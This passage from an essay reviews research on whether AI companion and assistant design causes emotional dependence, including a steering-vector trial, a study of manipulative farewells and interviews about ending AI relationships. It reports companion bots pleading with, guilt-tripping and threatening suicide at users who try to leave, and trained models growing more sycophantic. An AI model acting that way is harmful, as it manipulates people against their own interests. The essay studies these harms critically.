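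The loss to new users is easier to overlook. Knox and colleagues say that a companion harms someone who ends up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. They do not count a failure to benefit as harm. By that standard, the cooler model does not harm a lonely newcomer who would have found comfort in the warmer one. He still misses out on that comfort, and he has no way to know or complain about it.

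### Intending dependence, foreseeing it and failing to test for it

A company's responsibility for dependence also varies with what it intended and what it knew. It designs for dependence if it chooses features because they make leaving hard. Bernstein quotes a bot that answered a user's goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" A company that writes or rewards such lines to keep people from leaving is exploiting the bond, and the obvious remedy is to stop. Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence.

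More often, a company foresees dependence while pursuing another goal. It may keep a warm voice because users like it, knowing that a few of them will be unable to give it up. Training a model to maximise conversation time is another example, unless the company specifically wants users who cannot leave. Foreseen dependence may be defensible in the way a drug's side effects are, if the benefits are large and the company takes precautions. That defence is unavailable when dependence is the company's purpose.

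A company may also be unaware of harm because it never looked for it. Knox and colleagues blame short product cycles, which leave designers little chance to see how people behave late in a relationship. A two-week trial would not have revealed a problem with the man who asked about his heating bill. Manzini and colleagues therefore want developers to test assistants for the risk of emotional dependence, even where nobody intends it, and to reduce any risk they find. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) wants regulators to replace "ship then see" with "prove then scale", particularly for minors.

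If a rule forbids only intended dependence, a company can comply by never writing its intentions down. If the rule also covers dependence the company foresaw, the company's safest legal course is to run no studies. Only a duty to test for dependence removes the incentive to avoid finding out. Bernstein reaches a related conclusion from medical software, which American regulators currently oversee according to its intended purpose. Companion bots have no medical purpose, so she wants scrutiny to depend on their impact.

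Testing for impact is harder than asking about intent. The test has to run for months and distinguish dependence from harmless attachment. It also has to compare people who used different versions of the assistant, since some of them will have been lonely to begin with.

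## Whether design choices cause attachment

Prevention by design can work only if design affects how attached people become. If the man with the heating bill would have grown attached to any assistant that answered him patiently at midnight, a cooler manner would have given him less comfort without protecting him. Surveys of users can't settle whether design has this effect, because lonely people may choose warmer products. The most direct evidence comes from the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to versions of one model that differed in how strongly they encouraged friendship with the user.

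### How a steering vector works

The researchers treated relationship-seeking as a mixture of human-like cues (such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience) and bond-building behaviour (for example, gradual self-disclosure). Written instructions can make a model more or less relationship-seeking, but users can override them. When simulated users asked models given such instructions to change their manner partway through a conversation, the models' relationship-seeking scores shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

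Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector, which acts on a model's internal calculations. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before choosing the next word. Some traits of its replies correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations, and a steering vector is a list of numbers that points in one of those directions.

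To make the vector, the researchers first had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. A training program then adjusted the vector until adding it at one layer made the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The model itself, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, stayed the same. During conversations, the system changed the activations at that layer as follows:

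new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets the strength. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it strongly seeks a relationship, and at −1 it is formal and distant. The trial used five settings, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. Below, "warm versions" means the two positive settings and "cold versions" means the two negative ones.

In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and no less coherent. But the vector changes many behaviours at once. Over a slightly wider range of settings, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trial can therefore show whether these behaviours together cause attachment, but not how much of it is due to jokes, claimed feelings or simple agreement.

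### Four weeks of conversations

The 2,028 participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy, and to use an AI that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Participants rated the AI after each conversation and answered questions about attachment once a week. About 91% of those who started stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

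In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session with one of the same versions and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

The table gives the main effects in points on 100-point scales, averaged over the month or measured at its end.

| Measure | Warm versus cold versions | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
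| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal matters | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing the AI as more friend than tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Design clearly had an effect, which was largest on what people took the AI to be. How much they relied on it depended more on the topic than on the design.

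### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he barely enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this gap between wanting and liking.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people found the warm versions slightly less engaging and the cold ones more so. Separation distress, measured as sadness that the week's conversations were over, was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every group, but faster among people using the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Excitement also fades in human relationships as the bond deepens,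 but these participants came to feel less understood as well.

The researchers paid participants by the hour, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study, so some of the sadness may have been about the end of an easy job. That would apply to every group, so it cannot explain the 6-point difference, but it makes the overall level of sadness a poor measure of attachment to the AI.

Because ratings require no sacrifice, the researchers also tested whether participants would give up time for the AI. They told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once for the same pay. Some 44% said goodbye, though some of them were probably just being polite. Those who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who did not. The rate was highest with a moderately warm version, but it was also raised with the coldest one, so warm and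 cold versions did not differ on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank as the weeks passed. After four weeks, they had no detectable effect on emotional health (mood, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small average benefits or harms over that period, though a few people could still have done much better or much worse.

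### Comparing one session with a month

People who had talked to the AI for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked to it once. Repeated contact may have deepened the bond, but participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, and people who sign up for and finish four weeks of daily conversations may already be more inclined to say goodbye to software.

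The same problem affects a finding about wellbeing. In the month-long study, people randomly assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, so the choice of topic caused the difference. Compared with the single-session group, people who discussed politics appeared to have improved, while those who discussed emotional topics had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, but this interpretation is much less certain because it depends on comparing the two studies.

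### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. On this account, people welcome interest and humour from an AI but are put off when it gushes or claims to have lived a life. The replies were coherent at the highest setting, so garbled text did not cause the drop. The trial did not test the uncanny valley explanation, and the peak may lie elsewhere for people who seek out an intense romantic character on a companion app.

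If the curve is right, a developer that turns an extreme persona down to a moderate one could increase attachment. Most developers, however, start below the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of about 0.28, where the curve shows attachment still rising with warmth.

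### Why memory made little difference

Participants noticed whether the AI remembered them. Those with memory switched on rated its recall at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those without it. Memory had little effect on attachment and none on liking or wellbeing, but it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious.

Memory may have made little difference in the trial because a warm manner already gives the impression of being remembered. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version rated its personalisation 13 points higher than the others did. The conversations were also short and on topics from a list, so they gave the AI little worth remembering. Someone who has told an assistant about his brother for a year might care much more about its memory. The trial therefore offers little support for legal limits on memory, but it does not show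 that they would be useless.

### One extra case for every 23 people

Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in liking and wanting for each participant, measuring wanting by separation distress. Both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. In 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell. In the other 23.0%, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers call a sign that dependency may be forming.

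They then calculated the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected among the exposed − share affected in the comparison group)

For every 23 people who use a warm version for a month instead of a cold one, about one more has the pattern, or about 43 more per 1,000. The shares in the last column below are approximate, calculated from the published odds ratios.

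| Comparison | Number needed to harm | Additional cases per 1,000 | Share with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm versus cold versions | 23 | 43 | 25% versus 21% |
| Emotional versus political topics | 23 | 43 | 25% versus 21% |
| Warm version and emotional topics versus cold version and political topics | 11 | 91 | 27% versus 18% |

The figure of 11 is closest to real companionship, but it reflects two changes made at once, so warmth accounts for only part of it. The first figure is also less precise than it looks. A one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, gave a p-value of 0.025. A conventional 95% range around the 43 additional cases would run from about zero to nearly 90. The evidence for the combined effect of both changes is considerably stronger.

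At most, the pattern identifies people worth following for longer. It is not a diagnosis, because it depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in real trouble. People also liked the warm versions more at the start, so their liking had further to fall, and a user whose liking declined may still have liked the AI more than most users of a cold version did. About 18% of the people who spent a few minutes a day discussing government policy with a deliberately distant AI also showed the pattern, and few of them can have been emotionally dependent in the sense of finding it very hard to leave. The calculation did not include whether people had tried and failed to stop, or had neglected other parts of their lives.

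### Attachment to a plain chatbot

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the idea that warmth is the main cause of attachment. If it were, people should form weak bonds with a plain chatbot. The researchers recruited 110 users of Replika and Character.AI to talk once a week for four weeks to a simple text chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with no avatar, voice or invented personality. Participants rated the chatbot on 22 measures, and the researchers compared these ratings with each person's earlier ratings of their own companion.

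In the second week, the chatbot scored clearly lower on most measures, including attachment. The gap narrowed from the third week, and by the fourth the difference in attachment was small enough to be due to chance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can develop quickly even without extensive human-like cues. They put more weight on whether users see the AI as capable of thinking and acting, and on how actively users engage with it.

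However, the study is weak evidence about general-purpose assistants. The chatbot's instructions told it that it was an AI companion, and every participant already had an AI companion of their own. After the first session, participants' ratings of attachment to the chatbot were already close to those for their own companion. That was too soon for much of a bond to form, which suggests that people carried over their habits from one AI to another. The researchers themselves found strong signs of this. Only 84 participants remained by the last week, and the less engaged had been more likely to leave. The study also had no second chatbot for comparison, so it cannot show how much more attached people would have become to a warmer one. Even at the end, participants rated the plain chatbot as less irreplaceable than their own companion and expected losing it to trouble them less.

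Still, the study shows that people used to AI companionship can quickly start responding to a plain chatbot much as they do to a companion. For them, removing the avatar and the backstory may do little to prevent attachment.

### Voice, topic and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper reported that voice seemed to help with loneliness at first. The revised version reports no significant effect of any condition on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

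People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, whichever version they had. This is the trial's best-known finding, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so heavy use might make people lonelier, or lonely people might talk to chatbots more.

The null result conflicts with the British trial less than it appears to. An engaging voice is a much narrower change than the British trial's vector, which alters almost everything a model expresses about itself. The voice trial also divided 981 people among nine combinations, or about 109 in each, so it could easily have missed small effects. Its result does suggest that a developer shouldn't expect much from swapping one voice for another.

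Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, later used data from the same trial to study whom participants preferred to talk to about personal issues. Over the 28 days, participants' preferences moved from people towards AI, but only when conversations turned personal. In two further experiments, participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Those who got the AI became more willing to choose it again, even if they had asked for a person. So a lonely user who never wanted an AI confidant may come to prefer one because it was available when he needed to talk.

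### Agreement as a design choice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that isolates sycophancy, one of the behaviours combined in the steering vector. The trial assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no AI. The three AIs had the same instructions on tone and style, so they differed only in how they responded to the user's opinions.

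The affirming version narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from the AI and from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral version. It also slightly lowered their satisfaction with real social interactions, from 5.70 to 5.51, though they spent no less time with other people. They felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory between sessions. This is consistent with the weak effect of memory in the British trial.

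Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure separation distress, so their result is more about where people turn for advice than about attachment. But it concerns a choice developers make in training, and it suggests that a calm, professional assistant could still draw users away from their friends if it always took the user's side. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep this behaviour. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one.

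### Effects that do not depend on warmth

Some social effects of AI may not depend on its manner. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared.

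The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked the AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended, but general wellbeing did not change. Participants knew which group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), so the small effect needs to be replicated. If it holds up, AI use increases loneliness by displacing contact with people, without any attachment to the AI, and an assistant with no human-like cues would still have this effect.

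In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) made the opposite comparison by introducing people to a companion. They assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found that the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Three weeks with a new companion may be too short to change habits that regular users have built up over years. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break.

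### How much developers control

In the data behind the number needed to harm, about 25% of people with a warm version showed the dependency pattern, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. Switching everyone from warm to cold would therefore have prevented roughly one case in six. In the combined comparison, the reduction is roughly one in three, but to achieve it a developer would also have to keep users talking about politics instead of their own lives. Developers have only partial influence over what users talk about. An assistant can answer a question about a lease without asking how the user is coping, but it can't stop the user from bringing it up.

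A realistic change would probably achieve less than this. The coldest setting in the trial was more distant than most companies would want to sell, and moving a typical 2025 model to λ = 0 would be a much smaller step than going from the warm versions to the cold ones. The effect may also vary by country. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,400 people in which more human-like design made a chatbot seem more human overall, but had no significant effect in Egypt, India or Japan.

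However, the trials left out some of the strongest techniques. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that some apps make leaving harder by having the character act distressed, which appeals to the user's wish to look after it as well as their own need for comfort. No trial described here tested that directly, and ten minutes a day with an assigned AI is far less exposure than years of evenings with a character the user chose. Removing such tactics from apps that use them could have a larger effect than the trials suggest.

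The evidence suggests that design choices can make users of a general-purpose assistant somewhat less attached to it and much less likely to see it as a friend. Developers have less control over attachment that comes from the user's need to talk, because a patient assistant that is available all night will meet some of that need however it is designed.

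## The argument for prevention

Evidence that design affects attachment does not settle what developers should do about it. They could keep their assistants as they are and help the people who come to harm. The case for acting earlier also depends on what developers know, what users can choose and how much later help can achieve. It has five premises:

1. Developers' design choices raise the risk that users become harmfully dependent on an AI.
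2. Developers can foresee this risk.
3. Users cannot properly consent to it beforehand or easily leave afterwards.
4. Later remedies leave some of the harm unrepaired.
5. Prevention costs less than it saves.

If all five premises are true, developers should design assistants so that harmful attachments are less likely to form, rather than rely on limiting the damage later. A developer who rejects this conclusion has to argue that at least one premise is false. It might argue, for example, that adults are entitled to take risks they understand, or that it can wait and see who needs help.

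### What developers can foresee

The British trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence that design raises the risk. The main objection is that the effect was small, since most people who showed a possible sign of dependence would also have shown it with a cold version of the AI.

Developers have had plenty of warning. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, expected some owners to come to love their robot pets, and pointed to "strong commercial pressures" to make them as emotionally involving as possible. The MIT Media Lab's *We need to prepare for addictive intelligence* quotes a warning from OpenAI's then chief technology officer that AI could be "extremely addictive".

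But these warnings are too general to help a developer decide which of two versions of an assistant is riskier. Knox and colleagues describe their own map of how companions' traits lead to harm as speculative. In the British trial, a moderately warm version produced more attachment than a very warm one, which few designers would have guessed. It would be unfair to blame a developer for not predicting that result, but fairer to blame one that expects some users to become dependent and runs no tests to find out how many.

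### Consenting to an attachment

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets the same three conditions for consent as Manzini and colleagues: capacity, voluntariness and information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that in medicine, informed consent replaced an older reliance on the doctor's judgement and was meant to put patients in charge of their own care.

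The man who asked about his heating bill is a competent adult with the capacity to consent, and nothing in his first message suggests otherwise. A 13-year-old on a companion app may lack that capacity, and so may an adult in crisis. People in crisis are also especially likely to want someone to talk to.

It is less clear whether the relationship was voluntary. Nobody pressured him, but he was never offered a choice about having a companion. He chose to get help with a bill, then with a lease, and the attachment grew out of those choices. His preferences may also have changed as it grew, as participants' preferences did in the experiments by Shi and colleagues.

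Most of all, he lacks information about the risk. To understand it, he would need to know how often people like him become dependent, what stopping is like for them, and how long the company will keep the model he is used to. The developer could learn the first two by testing and decides the third, but a notice that he is talking to an AI includes none of this.

One objection is that nobody gives informed consent to falling in love. A woman who meets a charming man at a party cannot know whether he will hurt her, and he does not wrong her by being charming. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that members described falling in love with an AI much as people describe falling in love with each other. If we accept love without informed consent between people, it seems odd to require informed consent for software as we do for surgery.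 Being pleasant to someone also violates no right, so it is not clear that a developer needs permission to make an AI pleasant.

The developer of an AI companion runs no emotional risk and could have records of how thousands of earlier users fared, whereas two people who fall in love run similar risks and have no such records. The developer is more like an agency that hires out charming people as paid companions and knows that some clients have been unable to give them up. We would expect the agency to tell new clients this.

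That reply shows only that the developer owes users information, and the argument for prevention needs more than that. If a company explained the risk plainly and an adult signed up for a companion app anyway, his consent would be about as good as most consent to risky pleasures. The consent premise is stronger for people whom a warning cannot help, such as children, people in crisis and people who drift into attachment while using an assistant for something else. A warning on the first day would have seemed irrelevant to the man with the heating bill, and by the fourth month it would have come too late to inform his choice.

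### What happens when users say goodbye

The harder it is for people to leave a relationship with an AI, the more they need protection at the start. The best-known evidence that companion apps make leaving harder comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), they found that between 11% and 20% of users say goodbye before logging off, as they would to a person, which gives the app a signal that they are about to leave.

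The researchers collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six real apps. A language model played the user, exchanging four messages with each companion before the researchers sent a stock farewell. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

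De Freitas and his colleagues then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. In one, 1,161 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one modelled on the apps' replies, and participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The table gives the average number of messages they sent after the reply and how long they stayed. The shares add up to more than 100% because some of the apps' replies used more than one tactic.

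| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Further messages | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| The user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| The companion is hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
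| A hint of something to come | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The study's most quoted result is that manipulative farewells can lead people to send up to 14 times more messages after saying goodbye. That figure came from the hint of something to come, and it is large partly because people who got a neutral reply sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the hint kept people for about a minute and a half instead of 16 seconds. Curiosity rather than enjoyment explained the effect of the hint, while the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were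 leaving.

A further experiment found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The tactic therefore works even when the bond is weak, so the study is better evidence about manipulation than about attachment. It can't show how hard it is to leave a companion after two years.

### Companions that resist breakups

Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts of their chats. Six had formed the relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

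One woman had a relationship on Character.AI with a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. It criticised her clothes and told her she was overreacting. When she tried to end things, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it was not a real person, but it frightened her enough to make her wary of trying another AI relationship. Another woman decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

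A participant who used another app said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her, and that she used up her daily free messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that developers design companions to keep users from leaving. Their evidence shows what the companions wrote, but not why. The suicide threat may have come from a model playing a disturbed character as a stranger had written it. The researchers also recruited a small sample through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and participants chose which excerpts to share, so the interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so leaving was possible.

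### Whether a ban on manipulation would be enough

Most of this evidence supports forbidding companions to plead, threaten or hint at secrets when a user says goodbye, which is a narrower measure than prevention by design. A developer could do this and leave companions otherwise as warm as before. Flourish shows that an app can do without these tactics. Chen and Hiniker's first recommendation is to let users leave, and they think companions can meet people's need for relationships without exploiting it.

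However, a ban on manipulation would not have covered what happened to some of the interviewees. One man wanted to give up Kindroid, another companion app, but went back because its characters waved and moved their mouths when they talked, not because they begged him to stay. The woman with the exam had earlier told her Replika that she would like to go out and meet people. It encouraged her to go, as a careful designer would want, and added that until then she would always have it. It is hard to write a rule that forbids that last remark without also forbidding kind ones.

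*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a framework for teenagers' use of AI companions, treats ease of leaving and strength of attachment as separate problems. To make leaving easy, it recommends that companions never show jealousy or distress when users disengage. It also says designers should recognise that close attention and a good memory can strengthen attachment. A companion that never showed jealousy or distress could still be very hard to give up, because the user would lose something he loves. People also find it hard to leave good friends, so this difficulty does not prove that the companion has trapped the user.

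The farewell study and the interviews therefore strongly support banning manipulation in both general-purpose assistants and companion apps, but they add only a little to the case for making assistants less warm.

### Whether companies would repair the harm

Some harm can't be repaired by the time anyone notices it. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, cites the case of a Florida teenager whose suicide was blamed on his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The company closed open-ended chat to under-18s only after the case became public. Less extreme losses can also last. For example, a man who has neglected his friends for a year may not get them back when his assistant suggests calling them.

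The best objection to prevention is that most attached users need no remedy, as the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied suggest. A developer that waits can help the few who are in trouble and leave everyone else alone. But this only works if the developer can find those few and wants to help them, and its revenue and training methods may interfere.

If a company earns more the longer people talk, its most dependent users may be among its best customers, and making them less dependent would reduce its income. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that an app whose revenue depends on engagement will be "tempted to leverage" the moment when a user says goodbye. Subscriptions weaken this incentive but don't remove it. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has little reason to prolong conversations, because each extra message adds computing costs, but it still benefits when users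 are unwilling to cancel.

Competition for customers will not necessarily correct this. In their last experiment, De Freitas and his colleagues showed people a farewell exchange from an imaginary app. Compared with people who read a neutral goodbye, those who read guilt-inducing or restraining messages were much more inclined to say they would stop using the app. Those who read a hint of something to come, which was the most effective tactic, were no more inclined to leave. Interviewed about the study in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas suggested that regulators might need to define which tactics of this kind are acceptable.

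Training can lead to similar results even if nobody at the company intends them. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single replies, but dependence develops over weeks. In the British trial, the warm versions' early lead in engagement mostly faded, while separation distress rose. A developer that relied on first impressions would have chosen a warm version and missed the later distress. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), which draws on real chat logs, also warns that training chatbots to be more responsive and satisfying can deepen attachment.

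The same ratings could weaken a remedy. Suppose that at one in the morning the assistant tells the man with the heating bill that he might sleep better if they stopped there. He may well rate that reply below one that keeps him company. If the company trains on his rating, the next version will be a little less likely to suggest sleep. How much of this happens in commercial products is uncertain. De Freitas and his colleagues could not tell whether the manipulative farewells came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

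These incentives are also a reason not to trust companies to prevent attachment, because a company that profits from dependence has no more reason to avoid creating it than to treat it. They mainly support outside pressure, whichever approach a company takes. One advantage of prevention here is that outsiders can check much of it. The Harvard researchers needed only some accounts and a list of farewells to find out how six apps behaved. They would have needed private conversations held by a company to learn whether it responds well to users who have been dependent for months.

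### What prevention has to save

The claim that prevention does more good than harm is easiest to defend for design changes that remove nothing users value. Enjoyment was not why people stayed in the farewell experiment, so users would lose almost nothing if the pleas were removed. The claim is much harder to defend for warmth in general. The warm versions in the British trial had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health after four weeks, which suggests that users would lose little without them. But people liked the warm versions more, and warmth may matter a great deal to a lonely minority even if there is no benefit on average.

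### The argument from deception

A separate argument for prevention does not depend on anyone being harmed. Sparrow made a version of it against AIBO, a robot dog that Sony advertised as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Some researchers had proposed giving robot pets to lonely old people.

Sparrow argued that most of what makes a pet valuable comes from a relationship with a creature that has experiences. A robot has none, so its owner can enjoy these benefits only by mistaking it for an animal, perhaps unconsciously. He thought that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that they fail in it when a delusion leads them to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. He was reluctant to call the owners unethical and placed most of the blame on manufacturers. In his view, manufacturers do wrong if they intend people to become attached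 because of false beliefs, and may do wrong even if they only foresee it.

To support this, Sparrow imagined connecting our grandparents to a machine that convinces them they are dancing and skiing with friends while they lie in a drab nursing home. They would be overjoyed, but he expected few readers to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents learned the truth and chose to stay connected.

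Sparrow could therefore object even to a harmless attachment, such as the contented 78-year-old widower's. If his comfort depends on believing at some level that the AI cares about him, Sparrow would say that it adds nothing to his life and that the developer wronged him by encouraging it. No later remedy could answer this objection, because the wrong lies in the attachment itself, even if nothing goes badly afterwards. Sparrow did not object to robots as entertainment, so the widower could still enjoy the AI as he might enjoy television.

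Much depends on whether users are deceived. Luria told Karpas in an interview that almost all users know they are talking to an AI. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, found that they felt real emotion while knowing that the chatbot was artificial. One man Chen and Hiniker interviewed said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but "I still feel that she exists". Sparrow anticipated such cases. He held that people who love a robot as they would a pet, while admitting that it is inanimate, must have subconscious mistaken beliefs. This claim is very hard to test because he treats the affection itself as proof of the mistake.

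Another explanation is that people respond to AI as they do to fiction. People cry over characters in novels without believing that they exist, and *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* uses research on this puzzle to argue that affection for robot pets does not involve the sentimentality Sparrow objected to. Love may not require a belief that it is returned, either. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, reject friendship with AI but report that its defenders accept one-sided relationships as genuine love. The comparison with fiction is weaker when the character denies being fictional. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a woman's companion on DeepSeek told her that its existence was "simply the truth".

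Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose a more flexible standard in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*. They argue that developers should design an AI to evoke emotions that fit its real capacities and moral status (how far it matters for its own sake). A user "overshoots" by responding to a system as if it had more moral status than it does, and "undershoots" by responding as if it had less. Users can hold a correct belief about a system and still have emotions that don't fit it. For example, they may believe a label saying that a system is not sentient, yet still feel that someone is there because it has an expressive face.

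This standard would probably allow the widower's attachment. Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that affection for stuffed animals and fictional characters can be healthy, and that someone may mourn an AI companion as they would a character in a film. They object when the feeling influences real decisions. Their example is a parent who is inclined to spend money on luxury features for a chatbot when a child needs emergency dental care. Even if the parent pays the dentist in the end, the developer has created an inclination the parent should not have. The widower would overshoot if he began turning down his daughter's invitations to avoid leaving the AI alone in the evening.

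Others tie the objection more closely to harm. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) warn that an illusion of sentience can lead people to trust robots too much and to use robots as companions for vulnerable people, and they suggest legislation to prevent the harmful effects. Luria calls human-like cues deceptive design and wants chatbots to avoid them by default. She thinks an AI can give emotional support without claiming that it sometimes feels the same way. But if deception is wrong only because it leads to harm, it is another way design can create risk and belongs under the first premise of the main argument.

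These arguments assume that we know what the AI is. Sparrow said that his argument would no longer apply if someone built a robot with a real personality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy requires reasonable confidence about a system's moral standing. Where that confidence is lacking, the paper advises designers to avoid interfaces that encourage users to infer sentience from human-like behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Sebo would have the design reflect the uncertainty, for instance by training models to say that their moral status is unclear and explain why.

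They also describe the opposite mistake. They imagine a sentient AI that wants to live, housed in a plain box that can only display a message asking whether to continue with its deletion. Users would find it easy to press "yes". The unemotional design would deceive users about that system, just as a charming design deceives them about a system that feels nothing. The argument from deception therefore supports making assistants less warm only if they feel nothing.

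## Autonomy, benefits and the charge of paternalism

The case against broad prevention starts with adults who know that an AI feels nothing and want its company anyway. Competent adults choose their own friends and lovers, often badly, and other people rarely claim a right to stop them. Many users also say that talking to an AI helps them. If designers make an assistant less warm, someone with plenty of friends may barely notice, while an isolated user loses part of the only company they have.

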